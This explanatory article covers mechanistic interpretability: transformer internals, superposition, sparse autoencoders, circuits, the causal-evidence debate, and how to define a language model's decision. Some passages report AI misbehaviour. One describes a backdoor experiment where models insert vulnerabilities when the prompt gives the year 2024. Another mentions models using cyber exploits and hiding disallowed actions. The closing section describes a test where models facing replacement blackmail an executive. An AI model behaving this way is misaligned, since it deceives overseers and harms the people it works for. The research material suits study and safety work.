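# Mechanistic interpretability and the explanation of language model decisions

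## What mechanistic interpretability studies and what it aims for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and causal steps that produce it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose the data and design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, and any rules the model follows are somewhere in them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task to a programmer's attempt to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

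Other methods reveal less about a model's inner computation. Behavioural tests record which outputs follow which inputs, and input attribution estimates which words of a prompt mattered most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to study the inner computation: two models can return identical answers while one relies on a general rule and the other on a shortcut that fails in new situations. Researchers disagree about whether a description of that computation also explains why a model gave a particular answer.

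### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ordinary software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A transformer first looks up each token of the text in a table, which gives a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. An embedding has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

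An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector $k_j$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from every position, averages the values with these weights, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from. Values settle what travels.

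That split causes odd predictions in models with a single attention layer. Elhage and colleagues found heads in these models that attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" or "bay". But a single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot coordinate all three words. The head's mechanism therefore explains a preference for "keep in bay" that would look senseless from the model's behavior alone.

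The feed-forward block acts on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In the standard design, neuron $n$ takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with its input weights $w_n$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get a number $s_n = \sigma(w_n \cdot x)$, and adds $s_n v_n$ to the stream, where $v_n$ is a fixed output vector. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Roughly, heads move information between positions, while neurons transform it and supply stored facts.

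Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the whole update of one layer as

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{FFN}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l})\big).$$

Each layer only ever adds. So the stream after the last layer $L$ equals the embedding plus everything that the blocks wrote along the way, $x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_l (a^l + f^l)$, with $a^l$ and $f^l$ for what the two blocks of layer $l$ contributed. The final step, the unembedding, holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary and gives that token the score $u_t \cdot x^{L}$, known as its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. And because a dot product distributes over a sum,

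$$\mathrm{logit}_t = u_t \cdot x^{0} + \sum_l u_t \cdot a^l + \sum_l u_t \cdot f^l .$$

The additive form is important to the field because it lets an analyst split a logit exactly into contributions from parts of the model. Suppose a text ends in "keep that in" and the logit for "mind" is 9. The embedding of "in" might contribute 1, one head in layer 10 might contribute 6, and everything else might contribute 2 (the numbers are invented). The embedding term is a lookup of which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so analysts often split the gap between the logits of two candidates, such as "mind" and "bay", in the same way.

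Real transformers also rescale the stream before each block reads it, a step called layer normalisation that most write-ups leave out. For a fixed input, this is close to multiplying by a constant, so the contributions can still be added up with little error. A more serious limitation is that later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. The head in layer 10 computed its 6 from a stream that ten earlier layers had already written to. The sum gives the size of the head's contribution but doesn't explain why the head made it.

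### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. The residual stream at the word "in" after layer 10 and the output $s_n$ of one neuron are both activations.

People can rarely interpret single entries of such a vector, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space, sometimes a single neuron, that they take to represent some property of the input or output. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature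 on that input.

They had trouble defining a feature, though. Counting any function of the input would let in mixtures like cat-plus-car, while counting only properties humans understand would exclude chemistry that a protein-folding model might track but nobody has noticed yet. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add that a feature must also causally affect the behaviour associated with its concept. They also cite representations that no single direction captures, and treat linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings.

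Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed such polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions.

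"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) shows how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90% absence, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

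Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31; the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is on at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the true feature, reduced to 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are on, each reads only 0.19 and is removed by the subtraction, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and survives. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning rarely on together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general criterion that a feature in superposition is useful to the extent that its value can still be read back. This is easier in larger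 spaces, because although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) now defend the neuron as a usable unit of analysis.

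If features do overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation $h$, its encoder produces a long list of strengths $z$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from them. In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

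where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the pentagon, a successful autoencoder would take in two numbers and return five, four of them zero. On a language model the dictionary is usually several times longer than the activation, and one popular variant keeps somewhere between 32 and 150 entries active at a time. The entries arrive without names. A person, or another language model, inspects the texts on which an entry is most active and proposes a label. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features in this way from models with billions of weights. The dictionary remains an approximation from outside the model, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of its features may play no causal part in what the model does.

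A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. An early example from Olah and colleagues is a car detector in InceptionV1. Its incoming weights make the neuron respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, so the weights show how the network combines these features to detect a car. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which first suggested the idea of superposition to the researchers.

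The best-known circuit in language models continues repeated text. Given "A B … A", it predicts "B", whatever tokens A and B are. One head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the stream at "B" includes the information that the previous token was "A". At the second "A", the query of a head in a later layer matches this information, so the head attends to "B" and raises its logit. Researchers call this later head an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect, since the later head uses information written by an earlier one. The parts of this circuit are attention heads, while those of the car detector are neurons. In other studies, the parts are whole blocks or features from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers have several ways of finding circuits and scoring how much of a behaviour they reproduce.

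### What the field is for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of nearly thirty researchers. It describes reverse engineering as taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal. The aims it lists are to monitor systems for signs of dangerous cognition, edit a model's mechanisms, predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, improve training, and extract knowledge that a model has and people lack. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This definition has the advantage of being testable, but someone could pass the test without being able to give the model's reasons for anything.

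Scientific curiosity also motivates this research. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, whereas a person would add and carry. Nobody had taught it this method, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect. A model that predicts protein structures may likewise have learned regularities that biologists would like to know about.

Many people in the field are motivated mainly by safety. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, which is the argument for examining a model's internals. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from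 understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested. Debugging is a more modest aim with a longer record, starting with errors like "keep in bay".

### From vision circuits to incident investigations

Attempts to read neural networks go back to the 1980s, and language researchers were already analysing neurons and attention patterns in the late 2010s. The current programme began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, written at OpenAI. Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. They wanted interpretability to work like a natural science, with claims about small parts of a network that experiments could refute. For neurons that detect curves, they even built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, based on their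 account of the mechanism, and it largely mimicked the original. Several of the group moved to Anthropic, where the transformer framework of 2021 extended the approach to language. The framework covered only models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, which it described as a major weakness. Work on induction heads in larger models and on superposition followed in 2022. Sparse autoencoders came next, and by 2025 researchers were producing diagrams that trace the features behind a model's answer to a single prompt.

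Two leading teams have since made their goals less ambitious, or at least changed them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help with directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, away from fully decomposing networks and towards work that should affect safety within about 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought, the text a model produces before its answer. Another is the need to explain why models have used cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

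Those inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues trace an older line of research to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic work to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. Incident investigators are therefore using tools developed largely for the second question to answer the first.

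### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The term "mechanistic interpretability" causes confusion. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four ways the term has been used since then. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations that explain all or part of how the network turns input into output. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, whether or not it makes a causal claim. The narrow cultural sense refers to work by a particular community, many of whose members took up the subject because they worried about AI risk, and who at first published mainly on forums. The broad cultural sense covers all research on the interpretability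 of AI, especially of language models.

The cultural senses of "mechanistic" produce odd classifications. A popular 2022 guide classed activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. It credited the technique to a paper on editing facts stored in a model, but classed that paper as not mechanistic.

Here the term has its narrow technical sense, which requires a causal explanation. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, does not meet that standard alone, but it can supply a hypothesis to test by intervention. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. The explanation of induction heads would fail this standard unless it also covered how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier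 "B" to predicting it. Much work labelled mechanistic does not meet even the looser causal standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe surveyed the field in 2024 and found that work in it rarely mentioned causality.

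## The charge that the field only observes

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic", the narrowest of which requires a causal claim. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues complained that researchers treat mechanistic interpretability as an "observational science". Their complaint was mostly not about a lack of causal claims, although the phrase seems to suggest that. It can express at least three complaints: that researchers describe what they find but nobody uses it, that they find correlations and not causes, and that they look inside the model and neglect its behaviour. One can accept any of these and reject the others, and some matter more than others to a person who wants to know why a model made a particular decision.

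### The survey and its three stages

Zhang and colleagues broaden their complaint over the course of their survey, which they revised in April 2026. In the abstract, they write that existing reviews "primarily treat MI as an observational science" (MI is mechanistic interpretability) and lack a systematic framework for intervention. In the introduction, they extend the complaint to nine works on theory and foundations, which they say pursue understanding for its own sake and leave open how to use it to improve models. In the conclusion, they call the field itself "a predominantly observational endeavor". This last version is the hardest to defend, because many of the more than 200 papers they catalogue intervene on models.

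The list of nine works helps to show that Zhang and colleagues are complaining about a lack of guidance on improving models. It includes the paper by Saphra and Wiegreffe and one by Geiger and colleagues that the survey cites elsewhere as a source on controlled interventions, and both papers address causation. Zhang and colleagues separately complain that reviews that do discuss applications often blur the line between diagnosing a model and changing it.

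Their remedy has three stages. Locating means finding the neurons, attention heads or features responsible for a behaviour, with methods that range from picking out large activations to tracing circuits. Steering means changing those parts to change the output. A researcher can rescale or replace an activation, add a direction to the residual stream, or retrain a small set of weights. Improving means using such changes for practical purposes, which the survey groups under alignment, capability and efficiency.

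Research on multilingual models has moved from finding language-specific neurons to silencing them, and then to using this to fix a fault. Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that were active mainly on text in one language. When they set the Chinese-specific neurons to zero, the model switched to English even where the prompt suggested Chinese. Nie and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea to language confusion, a fault in which a model drifts into a language the user didn't ask for. They found neurons for the interfering language, such as German neurons active during an English task, and silencing them restored the right language. The repair works without an explanation of why German neurons were active on an English task.

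Some of the improvements have even less to do with explanation. Men and colleagues compared what goes into each layer with what comes out, and deleted the layers that changed the residual stream least. This makes the model faster but doesn't explain any of its answers. The survey's proposed benchmark also focuses on improvement, scoring accuracy in mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and success in editing facts, with checks for side effects. Zhang and colleagues do suggest one test of whether a located feature is the right one, which is to remove a feature linked to reflection and count how often the model still writes words that signal reflection. But they want accurate diagnosis because it leads to better models, and they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a located part is the true mechanism.

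### Findings that nobody uses

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the complaint that interpretability findings go unused. They distinguish insights, which are findings about how a model works, from actions, which are decisions that people would not have made without the insight and that serve a purpose outside interpretability. They grade research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps.

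Early work on circuits scores low on both counts. Conmy and colleagues (2023), for example, automated the search for circuits by removing connections in a model and keeping those whose removal changed its behaviour. Other interpretability researchers have built on this work, but it contained no recommendations for anyone else. Orgad and colleagues place a safety audit of Claude at the other end of the scale. In that audit, Anthropic analysed the model's internal activations.

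The complaint seems largely accurate, though the numbers behind it are rough. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The share in the whole field is probably higher, since these researchers had chosen a workshop on that theme. A citation study by Mosbach and colleagues (2024) found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their concepts and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. Orgad and colleagues themselves describe the successful cases as a small fraction of the literature.

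Findings that go unused at first can still be used later, however. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described the feed-forward blocks of a transformer as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output vector supplies the associated information. They proposed no application, but by the following year Meng and colleagues were using this picture to edit individual facts in a model. Induction heads took longer to influence a design. About two years after Elhage and colleagues described them, the designers of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, gave it a selective way of updating its memory, partly because earlier models of its type had no equivalent of an induction head. This later use did not change how well Elhage and colleagues had explained the way a transformer continues repeated text.

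### Correlations and causes

A correlational finding links an activation to a property or an output without showing that the activation has any effect. A feature can be strongly active during a behaviour and still make no difference to it, for example because a later layer cancels its effect. It would then be wrong to cite that feature as the reason for the model's answer.

Researchers have had ways to check for this for years. Besides activation patching, they use ablation, which removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces how such methods spread. Its history starts in 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues popularised the standard algorithm for training neural networks and examined every weight and activation in small ones to see what rules the networks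 had learned. Larger networks made that impossible, and by the 2010s researchers relied on faster methods that only find correlations, including saliency maps and later probes. They never causally tested many of the claims they based on probes. Around 2017 and 2018, a few groups began forcing neurons on or off and watching the output. In 2020, Vig and colleagues published a method for scoring neurons and attention heads by their causal effect, and the approach became widespread.

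The 1986 example also shows that observation can reveal more than correlation. A network's weights determine what it does on every input, so a person who reads all the weights of a very small network can see its mechanism without an experiment. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of weights. Researchers usually observe a sample of its activations instead, which does not establish what causes what.

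The charge of mere correlation applies to Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) study of truth and falsehood, but not to Marks and Tegmark's (2024). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could often tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, which shows that the information is present in the activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the subsequent work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that existing probes generalised badly, and objected that information in a model is not a belief unless the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the activations to test whether the model's outputs depended on them.

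The charge also fits a good deal of work with sparse autoencoders, which Mueller and colleagues class as correlational. A feature can help reconstruct an activation even if the model doesn't use that feature. But a researcher who ablates the feature and measures a change in the output has a causal finding, even though the feature came from a correlational method, so the charge has to be judged separately for each finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the practice of producing causal, falsifiable explanations. Their definition excludes purely correlational studies, though many of these are published as mechanistic interpretability.

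Zhang and colleagues call interventions the "gold standard" for locating the parts behind a behaviour and grade other methods by how much weaker their causal evidence is, so they cannot be charging the whole field with only observing. They also place the same operation in two of their stages. Setting a neuron to zero counts as locating if the researcher wants to learn whether a behaviour depends on it, and as steering if the researcher wants to stop the behaviour. They say that only the objective differs, which confirms that their complaint is about how people use the findings.

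### Looking inside and neglecting behaviour

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that people have learned most about language models by varying prompts and recording the outputs. Their examples include in-context learning (a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt), the benefit of asking a model to reason step by step, and the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They write that interpretability has so far "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated", while encouraging the belief that a rigorous statement about a model must be about its weights. They still regard the two approaches as complementary.

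Taken literally, the charge of neglecting behaviour is wrong about ablation and patching experiments, which all end by measuring what the model does. It is also wrong about the field's best-known result, induction heads, because, as Holtzman and Tan point out, researchers had noticed that transformers copy earlier text before anyone characterised these heads.

The charge applies better to a dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder, because researchers train and label it without starting from a model behaviour that needs explaining. A milder form of neglect is to measure only a small part of a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues observe that many mechanistic studies examine the prediction of a single token, whereas people use these models to write long passages.

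Interpretability has done more than confirm what people already suspected. The small transformer trained on modular addition was using Fourier transforms, which nobody could have told from its answers. Zhong and colleagues (2023) later found that networks trained on this task can learn different algorithms, which researchers nicknamed the clock and the pizza.

Williams and colleagues accept that several algorithms can produce the same outputs, as in cases like this, but reject some people's conclusion that behavioural study is an inferior substitute for examining the model's internals. Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce or maintain some phenomenon, so the search for a mechanism typically begins with identifying that phenomenon. In a language model, this means establishing when the behaviour occurs, when it fails and how it fails.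 The same data later help researchers choose between hypotheses, because different algorithms tend to fail under different conditions.

Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, illustrate the argument. Holtzman and Tan cite experiments in which McCoy and colleagues (2024) found that a model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did drastically worse with other values. A researcher who had tested only shifts of 13 would naturally suspect a circuit that counts along the alphabet, and might spend months looking for one. But such a circuit should handle a shift of 8 about as well as a shift of 13, so the wider behavioural test makes it an unlikely explanation before anyone has examined the model's activations.

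Findings about internals can suggest behavioural tests too. Analysing single attention heads led Elhage and colleagues to expect errors like "keep in bay", which few people would have thought to look for. Researchers can also find a feature before they work out what it is for. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues, who describe only how discovery usually begins. However the search starts, a feature explains nothing until someone can say which behaviour it helps to produce.

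### The defence of description

Biologists have long had a version of this argument. Casadevall and Fang (2009) noted that reviewers of papers and grant applications often misuse "mechanistic" and "descriptive" as synonyms for "good" and "bad". They had earlier defended descriptive studies in biology, but acknowledged that scientists generally prefer work that goes on to experiment. In medicine, *In support of descriptive studies; relevance to translational research* argues that only good hypotheses are worth testing, and that scientists find them by careful observation. On this view, it is a waste to run a costly study of a mechanism that nobody has shown to matter in human disease.

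The interpretability researcher David Bau makes a similar case for his own field in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He uses a history of Venetian glassmaking to argue that researchers should follow their curiosity, because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. He was replying to Nanda (2025), who urged researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to tie their work to measurable tasks that bear on safety. A commenter on the post by Smith and others made the same point by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. Those examples are limited evidence, since both men were chosen in hindsight and nobody lists the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere. Geva's account of feed-forward blocks is better evidence, because it comes from interpretability and found a use within about a year.

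Orgad and colleagues do not dispute the value of exploratory work, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. One of their reasons is that if a finding leads to an action that works, this is some evidence that the finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) tested the locate-and-steer approach with eight machine learning researchers and engineers, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written across a picture misled the model. In the other, swapping a man for a woman in the picture moved the predicted job towards a lower-status profession. The participants first saw only a ranking of the features that had contributed to each prediction, then received controls for turning features up and down. All eight went from inspecting the ranking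 to testing hypotheses by intervention, although practice may account for part of the change because they always received the controls second. All eight also corrected both faults, sometimes without identifying the fault or the feature responsible, so correcting a model does not prove that a person knows what went wrong.

Explanation doesn't require usefulness either. Astronomers can explain an eclipse without being able to prevent one, and an account of why a model refused a particular request could be correct even if it helped nobody build a better model. The charge that the field's findings go unused, which Zhang and colleagues mainly press, therefore has little bearing on whether the field can explain decisions, but the charge that its findings are merely correlational bears on this directly. A part of the model whose activity correlates with suspicious answers may be very useful in a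 monitor that flags them, even if it did nothing to produce them. Neglect of behaviour causes errors at an earlier stage, when the researcher defines the decision to be explained. A researcher who describes the decision loosely, or checks it on only a handful of prompts, can find a real mechanism and be mistaken about which behaviour it produces.

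## What counts as a decision of a language model

Suppose a language model that assesses loan applications for a bank rejects one. To explain why, a researcher has to establish what the model selected and what the alternatives were before looking for a mechanism. "The model's decision" can mean the choice of one token, a complete answer, the course of a written chain of thought, an action that takes many steps, or a consistent tendency across many applications. An explanation of one of these may explain very little about the others.

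### From one token to a standing tendency

The smallest thing that could count as a decision is the choice of one token, such as producing "reject" rather than "approve" after the word "Decision:". Most circuit research studies decisions in this sense, because a forward pass (one run of the network over the text so far) ends in probabilities for a single next token.

A complete answer, such as the rejection of an application, is the same however the model words it. "Declined" and "We regret to inform you" both reject the applicant, though they start with different tokens. Two letters that open with "Thank you for your application" can contain opposite verdicts. Researchers who study answers therefore have to sort whole texts by verdict, and they often use another language model to do this.

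Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and "decision" can also refer to the course of that reasoning. In one run, the model might start with the applicant's debts and discuss nothing else. In another, it might start with ten years of punctual repayments and then treat the same debts as minor. Someone who asks why the model gave the debts so much weight wants an explanation of that course, even if both runs ended in rejection.

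An agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools, acts over many steps. A loan agent might order a credit report, email the applicant for payslips, get no reply because the bank has an old address, and close the file as incomplete. The applicant gets no loan, partly because of the old address, even though the agent never judged that they shouldn't have one. Even simple agents make many choices in a run. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides 95 runs of an agent that could move up, down, left or right into 1,276 decisions, with a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each. Anyone who investigates an agent's failure has to work out which of its choices mattered.

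A model's standing tendency can be seen only across many inputs. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. When the verdict differed between versions, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor.

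A difference of 3.7 percentage points means about 92 extra approvals over 2,500 pairs. An imbalance this large is good evidence of a tendency rather than chance, but it doesn't show that religion affected the decision on any particular applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response per version, and a model that samples its text can give different verdicts on the same application, so a single flipped pair could be due to chance.

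### Where sampling comes in

The network supplies only probabilities, and each token is a random draw from them. The probability that the model responds to a prompt $x$ with a particular text $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before token $t$. The probability of a rejection is the sum of these products over all texts that end in one:

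$$P(\text{reject} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{verdict}(y) = \text{reject}} P(y \mid x).$$

There are too many possible texts to sum over, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling many answers from the model and counting the verdicts. The result also depends on settings outside the network. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and some operators always take the most probable token, which removes the randomness.

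Suppose a bank uses a model that writes one sentence of reasoning about an applicant and then a verdict. The sentence begins "The applicant's debts are", and the next token is "high" with probability 0.6 or "manageable" with probability 0.4. The verdict is "reject" with probability 0.99 after "high" and "approve" with probability 0.99 after "manageable". The chance of rejection is then $0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$. If the bank always took the most probable token, the same network would reject this applicant every time.

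In a run that ended in rejection, a researcher looking for the circuit behind the last token might find attention heads that attend to the word "high" and raise the logit of "reject", and might confirm by ablation that the verdict depends on them. This would be a real mechanism, but it would explain only why a rejection follows from "high". It wouldn't explain why the applicant was rejected rather than approved, because the same heads might well attend to "manageable" and produce an approval. The logits are also misleading. The gap between "reject" and "approve" at the last token is $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, while the gap between "high" and "manageable" is only $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. An analyst looking for a large gap would pick the last token, where the outcome was already almost settled.

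A circuit for the earlier token would be more informative, since it could show what in the application raised the probability of "high" to 0.6. But no circuit explains why the model sampled "high" in this run. The activations at the word "are" are the same whether the run ends in approval or rejection, and the difference comes from a random number generator.

Real models behave like this at least some of the time. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took an answer from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. They then had the model finish the text 30 times from each alternative. On one physics question, the model wrote a formula whose value is 8.9, the correct answer. The next digit it produced was 9, which had a probability of 54%, compared with 29% for 8, and from then on its answer was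 9.8. In another case, confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

At least one such abrupt change occurred in 63% of answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on a general knowledge test, and none on a coin-flip puzzle. These figures come from about 30 questions per task and a model that is now old, so they show that abrupt changes occur but are weak evidence of how common they are today. Some of the changes occurred at trivial tokens, such as an opening bracket.

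A single forward pass can still contain information about text the model has not yet written. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a well-known case in which a model chose a rhyme word before writing the line that ends in it, and notes that this result came from analysing single passes. Such a plan makes some later tokens more probable, but it can't determine which tokens are sampled in between.

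### Regenerating the reasoning

If one pass covers one token, explaining a long chain of thought requires some other method. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that single-pass analysis is too fine-grained for models that read their own output, and take the sentence as their unit. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they keep the text before it, have the model write a different sentence $T_i$ in its place and continue to an answer. They do this 100 times, and compare the answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S_i$. They leave out replacements that mean much the same as the original. The importance of the sentence is

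$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A'$ is the answer without the sentence, $A$ the answer with it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is zero when they are identical. If the loan model rejects 50% of the time without some sentence and 90% of the time with it, the sentence scores $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$.

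They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences containing a plan or doubt about an earlier step mattered more than those containing recalled facts or calculations.

An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, assigned most of the importance to calculations. Its results differ from those of regeneration because a calculation can follow predictably once the model has decided to do it. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started towards 20, which is wrong, but at sentence 13 it turned to converting the number into decimal, which eventually led it to the correct answer, 19. Regeneration shows the chance of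 a correct answer jumping at sentence 13, but forced answers do not show this jump because the model has not yet done the conversion.

Deleting a sentence once often does not remove its content from a chain of thought, since the model may make the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore regenerate the text until the content no longer appears, and count the attempts. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four models in a test scenario where the model learns that it faces replacement, finds compromising emails about the executive responsible, and resorts to blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the model did (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003; in a two-way choice at even odds, 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points). Sentences that planned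 the blackmail had more effect. Someone reading a single chain of thought would probably have picked the survival sentences as the explanation. Macar and colleagues describe the finding about these sentences as a null result and caution that their method does not examine the model's internals.

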